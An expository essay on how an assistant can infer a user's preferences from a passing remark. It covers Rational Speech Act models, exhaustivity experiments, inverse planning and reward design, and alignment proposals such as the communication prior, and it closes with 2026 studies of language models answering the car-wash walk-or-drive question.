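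The participants who then acted as listeners imagined asking Alex what she had ordered. Most got the answer "The sandwich", and the rest got "The sandwich and the soup". They said how likely it was that she had ordered the soup, with their earlier slider setting still visible. The participants who acted as speakers learned what Alex had bought and typed what they thought she would answer. After the attention check, 222 listeners and 224 speakers remained.

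Listeners showed no sign of the reversal. Of the 147 who read the answer "The sandwich", only 15 thought the soup more likely than they had before. The basic RSA model predicts such responses when the prior is high, but they were more common when it was low. Accidental movements of the slider would produce this pattern, since a low setting leaves more room above it. Priors did affect interpretation, though. After Alex's answer, people who had expected her to buy the soup still thought it more likely than people who hadn't.

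All 72 speakers who knew that Alex had bought both items mentioned both or named the deal, so none of them used the short answer. When she had bought only the sandwich, speakers who had expected her to buy the soup too were somewhat more likely to rule it out explicitly, as in "just the sandwich". The effect was small but statistically significant. It supports the only part of the RSA account that held up, which is that people take more trouble to be explicit when the listener would otherwise guess wrong.

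The speaker and listener results don't fit together as the theory requires. No speaker said "the sandwich" after buying both, so a listener who knew how speakers behave should have concluded that Alex had almost certainly not bought the soup, whatever the listener had expected beforehand. But the actual listeners' expectations still influenced their conclusions. Cremers and colleagues conclude that speakers and listeners can't both have been rational and well informed about each other.

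### Building "only" into the meaning

Cremers and colleagues then fitted nine models to the data. Some keep one literal meaning for "the sandwich". Others treat the phrase as ambiguous between that meaning and "only the sandwich", as if it sometimes contained a silent "only", an operator that many linguists think grammar provides. In the ambiguity models, the exhaustive reading comes partly from what the words mean, so the listener doesn't have to derive all of it from costs and priors.

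The table gives each model's AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower is better. The last column comes from a further analysis in which Cremers and colleagues required the models to give the speakers' two longer answers the same cost, because those answers had turned out to be almost the same length, at 35.8 and 35.7 characters on average.

| Model | How it treats "the sandwich" | AIC, costs free | AIC, equal costs |
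|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationist, two versions | Ambiguous; a speaker giving a full answer avoids it if either meaning is false | 492 and 509 | 514 and 529 |
| Wonky world | One meaning; the listener is unsure what the speaker takes for granted | 492 | 591 |
| Lexical intentions, two versions | Ambiguous; the speaker has one of the meanings in mind | 551 and 593 | 555 and 591 |
| Wonky world, strictly Bayesian version | One meaning; the listener keeps their own prior | 561 | 670 |
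| Lexical uncertainty with a silent "only" | Ambiguous; the listener is unsure which meaning the speaker uses | 593 | 591 |
| Lexical uncertainty, unrestricted | Ambiguous; it may also mean "the sandwich and the soup" | 653 | 671 |
| Basic RSA | One meaning | 659 | 674 |

Cremers and colleagues conclude that the best models build exhaustivity into the meaning. The evidence is less clear than their abstract suggests, because the "wonky world" model, which does not, tied for first place when costs were free to vary. It did so by assigning no extra cost to "the sandwich and the soup" but a cost to "just the sandwich", which is hard to justify when both take about the same amount of typing. With equal costs, it fell well behind both supervaluationist models.

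The supervaluationist model, which Benjamin Spector first proposed for plurals, shows how a silent "only" prevents the reversal. A speaker who wants to give a full answer won't use a phrase that is false on one of its meanings, so they won't say "the sandwich" if Alex bought both items, however strongly the listener expects soup. But the speaker might be answering a narrower question, such as whether Alex bought a sandwich. The soup is then irrelevant, and "the sandwich" is a good answer whether or not Alex also bought soup.

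### What the experiment implies for an assistant

The experiment asked what Alex had ordered, which calls for a complete list. The supervaluationist model fitted best with an 89 per cent probability that speakers were answering that full question. No one asked our user for a list of criteria, so if the assistant copied the experiment's listeners, it would treat a volunteered remark as a complete answer.

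The supervaluationist model shows how much this matters for the hotel request. I keep the earlier costs and a prior of 0.90 that price matters, and treat the two meanings of "quiet" as equally likely. If the user is listing every criterion, someone who cares about price never says just "quiet", and someone who cares only about quiet says it 70 per cent of the time. If the user is commenting only on quiet, both kinds of user say it about 67 per cent of the time.

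If the assistant assigns an 89 per cent chance that the user is giving a full list, the probability that price matters falls from 0.90 to 0.49, and the assistant books hotel A. If it assigns a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 0.89, and it books hotel B. The model, the prior and the user's words are the same in both cases, so the choice of hotel depends on what the assistant takes the question under discussion to be.

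The experiment also gives no support to an assistant that becomes *more* confident that price matters when it hears "quiet". But an assistant can keep a high prior even if the user didn't mean to convey it. Cremers and colleagues make a similar point with an example about Mary and Peter. If the question was only whether Mary came, the answer "Yes, she did" may well lead the hearer to think that Peter probably came too, although the speaker didn't intend to say anything about him.

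The findings about speakers are more directly useful. If people spell out what a listener wouldn't expect, travellers who don't care about price will sometimes say so. This supports keeping price in the calculation when the user doesn't mention it, though the experiment was about lunch orders and found only a small effect.

### When the listener is unsure of more than the state

The basic model assumes that the speaker knows the true state, that the speaker and listener share the same prior, and that both know which question the speaker is answering. Researchers have relaxed each assumption. The table applies each relaxed version to the hotel example, with the new uncertainty set at 50 per cent. None of these versions uses a silent "only".

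| Model | Belief that price matters after "quiet", prior 0.50 | Belief that price matters after "quiet", prior 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RSA | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Half of users don't know whether price matters to them | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| The usual prior has a 50 per cent chance of not applying | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| The user has a 50 per cent chance of commenting only on quiet | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, studied speakers with partial knowledge. In their model, a speaker who doesn't know the true state chooses the message with the highest average utility across the states they think possible. In the experiment, a speaker looked at one, two or all three objects in a set and then said, for instance, that some of the objects had a certain property. Listeners divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of objects with that property. They inferred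 "not all" when they knew the speaker had looked at all three, and this inference was weaker when the speaker had looked at fewer.

A traveller who hasn't thought about price is in the same position as a speaker who has seen only some of the objects. Either of the longer messages might be false of them, so "quiet" is the only safe choice. If every user were like this, the assistant would learn nothing about price from the word and would keep its prior. If half were, its belief would move about half as far as in the basic model. Bond and colleagues' students failed to name about half of their own objectives, which suggests that an assistant should take this possibility seriously.

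The third row of the table comes from Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, who found that the basic model greatly overestimates how much people's knowledge of the world influences interpretation. Told that some of the marbles someone threw into the water sank, a listener who followed the basic model would conclude that they probably all did, since marbles normally sink. Real listeners are much less inclined to. In the revised model, the listener thinks the speaker may be taking something unusual for granted, such as marbles of different materials. The listener works out the state and the speaker's assumptions together:

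L₁(*s*, *b* | *m*) ∝ S₁(*m* | *s*, *b*) × P(*s* | *b*) × P(*b*)

Here *b* indicates whether the usual background assumptions hold, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If they don't hold, the model replaces the usual prior with one that gives every state equal probability.

In the hotel example, belief that price matters then falls from 0.90 to 0.68, which is low enough to move the booking from hotel B to hotel A. Only 0.02 of that fall comes from the user saying "quiet". The other 0.20 comes from averaging two equally likely priors, 0.90 and 0.50, which lowers the belief to 0.70 before the user says anything.

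Cremers and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. If people really thought there was an even chance that the marbles were peculiar, they should have allowed for that when researchers asked for their priors. In the stricter version they propose, the listener doubts the speaker's assumptions but keeps their own prior, and the hotel figure rises only from 0.90 to just under 0.91. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World* (He and Kaiser, 2025) compares revising the shared assumptions with doubting that the speaker is rational. Contrary to earlier findings, it reports that messages of little use to the listener don't always trigger the expected extra inferences.

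A weaker form of the idea is still useful for an assistant. A user who asks for "the quietest place in Lisbon, whatever it takes" has probably stopped relying on what is normal for conference travellers, while one who says "Somewhere quiet would be nice" gives little sign of that.

The last extension makes the listener uncertain about the question under discussion. Kao and colleagues used it in 2014 to explain hyperbole. A guest who complains that breakfast "cost a million euros" isn't answering the question of what it cost. They are expressing how they felt about the bill, and for that purpose a false number works very well. Goodman and Frank write the change into the speaker's utility, which now depends on a question *q*:

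U(*m*, *s*, *q*) = log (sum of L₀(*s′* | *m*) over every state *s′* that gives the same answer to *q* as *s*) − c(*m*)

If the user is addressing only the question "Does quiet matter to you?", the answer is yes in both states. All three messages convey that answer, so the user's choice depends only on the effort each message takes, and a user who cares about price is as likely to say "quiet" as one who doesn't. The assistant's probability that price matters therefore stays at its prior of 0.50 or 0.90. If the assistant is unsure whether the user was addressing the narrow question or the full one, the probability falls between the prior and the basic model's result.

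This extension can also represent the incidental reading, which the two-state example leaves out. If a user mentioned being a light sleeper only while apologising for a missed call, the assistant can't assume they had hotels in mind when they didn't mention price or express a stronger preference for quiet.

### Where the alternatives come from

All these figures depend on the three messages chosen at the start. Degen says that RSA "simply is not a theory of alternatives". Researchers decide what else the speaker could have said and what cost to assign each option. Removing one of the longer messages from the basic model shows how the choice of messages affects the results.

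| Messages available to the user | Belief that price matters after "quiet", prior 0.50 | Belief that price matters after "quiet", prior 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Without "quiet, price is no object" | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Without "quiet and cheap" | 0.56 | 0.95 |

If the model leaves out the message "price is no object", the reversal disappears. Every user who cares only about quiet then has to say "quiet", so the word is always evidence for the exhaustive reading. Cremers and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers underestimated the problem of anti-exhaustivity because they left such messages out, which amounts to giving them an infinite cost. In the lunch experiment, people said things like "just the sandwich" about as often as "the sandwich", so a realistic model has to include them. The size of the cost also matters, since raising it from 2 to 4 for "price is no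 object" moves the point of reversal from a prior of 0.73 to 0.95.

Degen sees the freedom to choose alternatives as an advantage because researchers can test which set best predicts what people do. For example, people find "some" a less natural description of a small group when number words such as "two" and "three" are also available. A traditional scale running from "some" to "all" doesn't include number words, but an RSA model can, and it then predicts this effect because a speaker would usually prefer the more exact term.

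An assistant has no researcher to list what the user could have written instead of each request. A traveller, for example, might have written "quiet but central", "under 150 euros if possible" or "anywhere I can sleep". Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, use language models to supply these alternatives. Their approach has three kinds of component. Proposers are language models that generate alternatives. Evaluators judge the alternatives, for instance by deciding whether each is true or how complex it is. Selectors apply fixed rules to choose an answer.

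Tsvilodub and colleagues built three systems on this plan. They follow theories of pragmatic reasoning other than RSA, but an RSA model needs the same ingredients. One system described a coloured shape so that a reader could tell it from up to eight similar scenes. It proposed descriptions, checked which scenes they fitted and added detail until only one scene was left. With four or eight other scenes, its descriptions ruled out more of them than descriptions from a single request to GPT-3.5, the language model the system used. But the system often kept adding detail after a human judge would have stopped, because its evaluator failed to detect that the description already fitted only one scene.

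Another system interpreted roundabout wording, such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". People usually take this to mean that he killed the sheriff in an unusual or indirect way, since otherwise the speaker would have said "killed". The system generated simpler descriptions of each possible event and rejected an interpretation if one of them would have expressed it. For roundabout wording, it chose the expected interpretation about 80 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 on its own almost always chose the ordinary kind of killing. For plain wording such as "killed", the system was again right about 80 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 alone was almost always right.

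Human raters found the proposed alternatives as natural as suitable ones the researchers had written by hand. The component that compared the alternatives' complexity was less reliable, and its answers changed with the wording of its instructions. Across the studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the language models were good at suggesting alternatives and making intuitive judgements, but worse at judgements that require a theoretical definition, such as whether one sentence strictly follows from another.

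The models they used, which also included GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, are now old, and newer ones may well be better evaluators. In the third system, which handled a wider range of implicatures, breaking the task into steps helped the weaker language models most. But even a perfect logician would have trouble judging some of the alternatives for a hotel request. "Anywhere I can sleep" might mean that the user will accept any price, or only that they don't mind which part of the city they stay in. An RSA model can't calculate anything until it is given the states that make the phrase true, so the assistant has to interpret each alternative before using it to interpret what the user said.

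## Inferring what the user wants from words and actions

An assistant that knows what the user meant by "somewhere quiet would be nice" still has to turn that meaning into weights. The calculations so far used hand-set weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for a user who cares about quiet and price. Some AI researchers infer what the user wants more directly, by asking which wants would make this user say this in this situation. They treat speaking as another action people take to get what they want.

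### From words to weights

These researchers represent a person's wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The weighted totals for hotels A, B and C are a simple reward function, so inferring our user's reward function means inferring the weights. Let *w* be the weights, *u* the user's words, *a* anything the user did, and *o* the options on offer. If words and actions each depend only on the weights and the options, Bayes' rule gives:

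P(*w* | *u*, *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*w*) × P(*u* | *w*, *o*) × P(*a* | *w*, *o*)

The first term on the right is the prior. The other two are the probabilities that a user with those weights would say what this user said and do what this user did. An RSA model of the speaker could supply the term for words. For actions, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose what they like best but sometimes make mistakes. Researchers call this calculation inverse planning because it reverses planning, which goes from wants to actions.

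Suppose our user mentioned quiet but had saved only hotel C to a list of favourites. The table uses invented priors and invented chances of making the remark. The chance of saving a hotel is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total.

| Reading | Prior | Chance of making the remark | Chance of saving C | Probability after the remark | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental (quiet 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.587 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
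| Salient (quiet 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.163 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Exhaustive (quiet 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.11 | under 0.01 |

Based on the remark alone, the average weight on quiet is 0.46 and hotel B scores highest by a comfortable margin. Once the assistant takes the saved hotel into account, the average falls to 0.30, and B beats C by only 7 to 6.85. Another equally strong sign that the user likes C would change the booking.

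Computer scientists were already using similar reasoning in the 1970s, though without the probabilities. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, describe a program that plays the clerk at a railway station's information booth. A traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the time. The program infers that the traveller wants the clerk to know the time, then that they want the clerk to tell them, and finally that they want to know the time. It answers, "Yes, at 3:15." Several inferences are usually possible, so the program uses rules of thumb to rate their plausibility.

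A clerk can also help with a goal that the speaker never meant to reveal. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) gives the example of a customer who asks "Where are the steaks?" and a clerk who replies "How many do you want?" The clerk infers that the customer wants steaks and decides to fetch them, even though the customer may have planned to get them without help.

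### Picking a flight and revealing a taste

Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is choosing one flight, but may also be showing that they like JetBlue in general. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that takes both into account. If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, the choice alone could mean that the user likes JetBlue or that they like expensive flights. The wording suggests that they chose it for the airline, and they may still prefer to pay less.

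The model assumes that speakers do a mixture of two things:

P(*u* | *w*, *o*) = α × P_action(*u* | *w*, *o*) + (1 − α) × P_taste(*u* | *w*)

P_action is the chance that a speaker who only wants to get the best flight on offer would use these words. P_taste is the chance that a speaker describing their general preferences would use them, regardless of which flights are on offer. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how "nearsighted" the speaker is.

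The same words can therefore reveal a lot or very little. Suppose that one traveller in five is a JetBlue fan who would pay up to $150 extra to fly with it, and the rest just want the lowest fare. Travellers who want the JetBlue flight refer to it by airline half the time and by price the other half. Fans describing their general taste mention JetBlue half the time, and other travellers never do. With α at 0.5, the listener's belief that the speaker is a fan depends on the fares:

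| Fares on offer | Using only the choice of flight | Treating the words only as a description of taste | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue $300, Delta $200, United $220 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JetBlue $200, Delta $300, United $320 | 20% | 100% | 33% |

A user who asks for the JetBlue flight when it costs more than the others must like the airline. But everyone chooses JetBlue when it is the cheapest, so the user may be naming the airline only to identify the flight. A listener who took the words purely as a statement of taste would then be certain that the user prefers JetBlue, which is probably false.

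The same applies to hotels. If the user had seen hotels A, B and C and asked for "the quiet one", they would have accepted A's distance and price, which makes sense only if they gave quiet a weight above 0.6. If the other two hotels had been just as remote and poor value, the same request would have shown only that the user preferred quiet to noise.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up people recruited online to play a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received a made-up set of preferences over eight features of flights, including airline and price. In each round both players saw three flights, and the other player, the assistant, could book one or ask the user to describe the flight they wanted. Correct bookings earned points, and earned more if the assistant booked without help. Both players lost points for wrong bookings. The scoring gave users a reason to say things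 that would be useful in later rounds. They wrote 2,568 messages, ranging from "i like the flight that is $64" to "anything but american".

The researchers then had their model infer each user's preferences from the messages and predict the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. A version that used only the choice of flight was right 52.8 per cent of the time, a version that used only descriptions of taste 57.8 per cent, and the full model 59.1 per cent. A model given a user's exact preferences on three randomly chosen features and nothing on the other five would score 60.2 per cent, so the full model had learned a fair amount but far from everything. These figures are dated, since the model relied on BERT, an early language model that correctly identified the flight a message referred to only 74 per cent of the time.

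Lin and colleagues observed informally that users tended to name the features they cared about most strongly. This supports the salient reading of a passing mention, but these users were trying to convey preferences they had been given. Those preferences were also random, so users couldn't treat "cheap" as too obvious to mention, the way real travellers can.

Words helped most when the model had seen only a few messages, as an assistant has with a new user. As a game went on, users kept mentioning the same features, while each new choice of flight gave the model a little information about all eight features. The model still couldn't always tell whether a message expressed a general preference or only identified a flight. A user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be pointing out which cheap flight they mean. If the model had known in each round whether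 to rely on the choice or the description, it would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time.

### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every speaker. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) links the balance to the speaker's horizon, the number of choices the speaker expects the listener to make using their words.

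Their example is a guide helping tourists pick mushrooms, whose value depends on colour and texture. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1". If *H* is the horizon, the guide tries to maximise:

(1/*H*) × (the tourist's reward from this patch) + (1 − 1/*H*) × (the tourist's average reward from future patches)

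A guide with a horizon of 1 cares only about the patch in front of them, where an instruction works perfectly. But if the instruction is to pick a spotted red mushroom, a tourist who takes it literally can only guess when the next patch has none. With a longer horizon, a description is more useful because it applies to mushrooms the guide hasn't seen.

People behaved much as the theory predicts. In an online experiment, 99 participants chose a total of 2,772 messages to advise tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. The researchers then had several model listeners interpret the messages and measured the listeners' average reward from future patches, where the best possible result was 1.75.

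| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes every message literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the actual horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon and the rewards together | 0.94 |

The last listener did best by using the type of message to infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking. An instruction suggests that the speaker has only this patch in mind, while a description suggests they are also thinking about later ones. By this reasoning, a user who says "I'm a light sleeper" seems to expect that to apply to any hotel, while "book the one by the park" concerns a single choice.

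However, all of the gain came from instructions. The best listener earned 0.42 more on average than the literal listener when interpreting instructions, but 0.07 less when interpreting descriptions, a small but statistically significant loss. Most preferences that people mention in passing are descriptions, so this is evidence against an assistant looking for an unstated meaning in every one.

The loss seems to come from a mistaken assumption about speakers. In the model, the guide chooses what to say only to increase the tourist's reward, so it will exaggerate if that helps, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. A listener based on this assumption puts substantial probability on values other than the one stated. The human participants almost always told the truth, so the literal listener was right to believe them. The model listener also inferred that features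 left out of a description mattered less, a mild form of the argument from silence. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truthfulness to the model of the speaker.

An assistant should therefore start by believing the description. If the user claims to be a light sleeper, it should plan for a light sleeper, without assuming that the user is exaggerating or hinting at something stronger. But it also has to infer how much the preference matters, because the experiment's descriptions included numbers and the user's did not. "Spotted mushrooms are worth +1" leaves little to infer about spots, whereas "I'm a light sleeper" leaves open how much farther away the user would stay, or how much more they would pay, for quiet. The experiment's instructions also had more room for improvement than its descriptions, since a literal listener gets nothing from an instruction about a mushroom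 that isn't there.

### A criterion stated before seeing the options

Our user asked for somewhere quiet without knowing that the only silent hotel was remote and poor value. Robot designers face a similar problem when they write down a goal before knowing everything the robot will encounter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so her instructions don't mention lava. A robot that follows them literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

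The proposed solution is to treat the stated goal as evidence of what Alice wants, and only about the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. If *v* is the goal she stated and *M* is the set of situations she was imagining, then:

P(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × R(*w*, *v*, *M*)) ÷ Z(*w*)

R is how well a robot pursuing *v* would do in *M*, judged by the true weights *w*. β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at stating goals, and Z adjusts for how well the other goals she might have stated would have done. In a world without lava, a robot that avoids lava behaves the same as one that ignores it, so Alice's stated goal gives no evidence about which she wants. In the simulations, a robot that reasoned this way and planned for the worst case avoided the lava.

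Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to Gricean pragmatics, with the designer as the speaker, and the comparison extends easily to the hotel request. Suppose the user was imagining two hotels that differed mainly in noise. One scores 8 for quiet, 7 for nearness and 6 for price, and the other scores 4, 7 and 7. If nearness and price count equally, the quieter hotel is better for anyone who gives quiet a weight above 0.11. "Somewhere quiet would be nice" is then equally good advice from a user with the default weight of 0.2 and from one who cares only about quiet. Neither had any reason to consider a silent hotel far from the conference, so the remark is weak evidence about whether they would accept hotel A.

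An assistant planning for the worst would compare each hotel's lowest possible total as the weight on quiet ranges from 0.11 to 1. These totals are about 3.3 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, so it would book B. But this assistant always prefers an option that is reasonable in every respect, even when the user would have loved one of the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot has the same fault, since it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution.

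The strength of this argument depends on what the user knew. Someone who has been to Lisbon three times for the same conference probably had the city's actual hotels in mind, including the remote ones, when they asked for quiet. Their request is therefore much better evidence of whether they would want hotel A.

### Watching as well as listening

People often give vague instructions because they expect their actions to make the meaning clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and mentions only a few important steps of it. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely someone pursuing that goal would be to take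 the actions observed, and uses a language model to estimate how likely they would be to give the same instruction.

In one test, a human and a robot in a maze had to reach one of four gems, using coloured keys to open doors. The human might ask for a red key when there were three, and only their movements would show which one they needed. In a simulated home, the human put three plates on a table and said, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant had to infer that this meant three of each. The table shows the average probability that each system assigned to the human's true goal.

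| System | Maze | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same model, using words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The same model, using actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that could also read images | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

CLIPS also filled in incomplete requests. When the human asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. GPT-4V's poor score is out of date and is weak evidence about current models. The advantage of using words and actions together is more likely to last, because it appeared in both settings with the rest of the model unchanged.

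Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if an assistant assumes everything so far has followed the human's plan, it may take its own inaction as evidence that the human doesn't need help. CLIPS avoids this by counting only the human's actions as evidence. Similarly, a hotel assistant that never showed the user any prices shouldn't infer from their absence that price doesn't matter to the user.

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is feasible for four gems but not for every combination of weights a traveller might have. It also can't ask questions. Later research has moved towards richer settings, and by 2026 Ying and others had published work on robots that follow spoken instructions.

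Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tested whether models could infer a preference the user had never stated. Each test showed a model three examples of what someone had done in a simulated home, then gave it an incomplete instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. The model had to work out which of the person's habits applied, such as washing fruit before cutting it. The tests covered 290 such preferences.

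In a later version of the paper, which includes models from 2026, GPT-5.5 identified the preference correctly 85 per cent of the time when it could read a log of the person's actions, and 50 per cent of the time when it could not. Its accuracy without the log varied widely between kinds of preference. It was right 82 per cent of the time about where things go or how to handle them, because common sense usually gave the right answer, but only 19 per cent of the time about the order in which someone likes things done. Default weights are probably also much better for some criteria than for others.

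Most models also did better when they first put the preference into words and then planned around it. For GPT-5.5, this cut the average number of changes needed to correct its plan from 14.0 to 7.5. Giving it the correct preference cut the average to 5.0. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble working out what a person prefers than acting on it. But the preferences they tested were mostly rules to follow, and a hotel assistant must also decide how much of one criterion to give up for another.

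### When the model of the speaker is wrong

All these methods depend on assumptions about how people speak and act, and wrong assumptions can make an assistant worse than one that takes people literally. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined this risk for literal people, who just do what they want, and pedagogic people, who choose actions that will teach the robot what they want.

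In their example, a robot watches someone walk along the pavement and has to decide whether walking on the grass is allowed. When grass is allowed, a literal person uses either route equally often, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a robot that assumes the person is literal gives a two-thirds probability to grass being forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching is certain that grass is forbidden, which is more confidence than the evidence supports if the person was just walking.

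A user who was carefully teaching the assistant their preferences would have mentioned price if it mattered, but one who was typing quickly might not have. An assistant that mistakes the second user for the first will conclude that price doesn't matter and book hotel A.

Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to assume people are literal. Let U be how well the person and the robot do together:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

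A "literal robot" assumes the person is literal, and a "pedagogic robot" assumes the person is pedagogic. The first and last steps hold because each robot responds in the best possible way to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is literal.

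They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves. Even with those participants, the robot designed for teaching behaviour did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, which explained part of the problem but by no means all of it.

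One answer is for the robot to work out what kind of person it is dealing with. Sumers and colleagues did this in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) by inferring the speaker's horizon and preferences together. In their simulations, a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind did worse than a literal one, and joint inference avoided this problem. Joint inference also gave the best results with the human messages about mushrooms.

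But Milli and Dragan had tried a similar remedy, and it didn't help. They gave the robot a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the participants' moves much better, but the robot's guesses about the tiles were no more accurate. A model can become better at predicting what people do without becoming better at inferring what they want. For example, an assistant might learn to predict very accurately which users write "would be nice" and still be unable to identify which of them need quiet.

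The two results may differ because the evidence differed. The mushroom guides' choice between an instruction and a description revealed a good deal about their horizon, while the moves on the grid gave no comparably clear sign of whether someone was teaching. Most requests to an assistant probably fall in between. "I always need a quiet room, so remember that" leaves little doubt that the user is teaching, but "somewhere quiet would be nice" could come from a user who is teaching or one who isn't.

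### The communication prior

Some AI safety researchers hope to apply the same reasoning to AI alignment. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), John Wentworth proposed that an AI should assume that whatever people give it is a message someone chose to communicate something, an assumption he called a communication prior. It would apply to instructions and even to the AI's own source code, so a system could notice when its program wasn't quite what the programmers intended and do what they meant instead.

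The attraction is what Wentworth called a basin of convergence. If the AI's initial model of people is close enough to the truth, it can use what they say and do to correct the remaining errors. A hotel assistant that slightly underestimates how much light sleepers mind noise could correct itself when the user objects to hotel C, but one that dismisses every complaint as politeness or habit would dismiss that objection too.

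Wentworth himself wrote that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". It still needs a good enough model of how people choose their words, and some way of pointing the AI at human values. Even in a simple game with coloured shapes, a speaker and listener who expect each other to choose well could use many different codes, so they have to settle on the same one. A commenter on the post added that if everything is open to reinterpretation, an AI that starts too far from the truth has no fixed assumptions to fall back on.

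Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, looked at a different difficulty, which is that each person's model of the other contains a simpler model of themselves. For example, a driver who flashes their headlights to tell you to check yours expects you to work out why, and you may realise that they expected this. In practice a few such layers of modelling are enough, and the inner ones can be very crude.

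Steiner hoped that learning human values might work in a similar way. Values aren't written down anywhere in the brain, so an AI can find them only by using some model of people. People have preferences about which model it should use, and may also have preferences about how to settle that question. In communication, each further layer is simpler than the one around it, but here each new layer has to contain all the earlier ones, so the problem grows. Steiner also saw no good way to turn inconsistent human behaviour into anything that deserves to be called preferences. A small example is a user who wants a quiet hotel when tired and a central one when rested. An assistant could model this user's choice of words perfectly and still not learn which preference should decide the booking.

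## What language models do with a criterion in a single request

When an assistant built on a language model recommends a hotel, its training determines how much a user's remark counts. The assistant doesn't normally write down that weight before it answers, so researchers have to infer it from the answers. In one revealing test, a user who wants a clean car writes, "The car wash is 100 metres away. Should I walk or drive?"

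The user has to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash. But the only detail the user gives is the distance, which is a good reason to walk. As in the hotel request, the user mentions one relevant consideration and omits another. A traveller can accept less quiet for a lower price, but however close the car wash is, the user can't wash the car there without bringing it.

### Walking to the car wash

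A version of the question with a distance of 50 metres spread on social media in February 2026, after four chat assistants had all recommended walking. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published the same month by the AI company Opper, found that only five models consistently chose driving. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 per cent chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5, which answered correctly in 7 of 10 attempts.

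In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at probabilities as well as answers. They compared how likely each of seven open-weight models was to answer "walk" and "drive" when the car wash was 100 metres away. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and a later version includes models as they stood that July.

Six of the seven models gave walking a higher probability than driving on all six phrasings of the question. These were four sizes of Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. On average, walking was between about nine times and about a million times as probable as driving, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B gave driving the higher probability on all six phrasings, by about 11 to 1.

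The researchers also asked about filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six models that preferred walking to the car wash got 9 of 108 prompts right, while GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and, for comparison, asked about going to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance. None of the seven models behaved as if the car were essential, which would have meant choosing to drive to the car wash at every distance and by about the same margin. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. The six models that got the question wrong switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres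 and 3 kilometres away.

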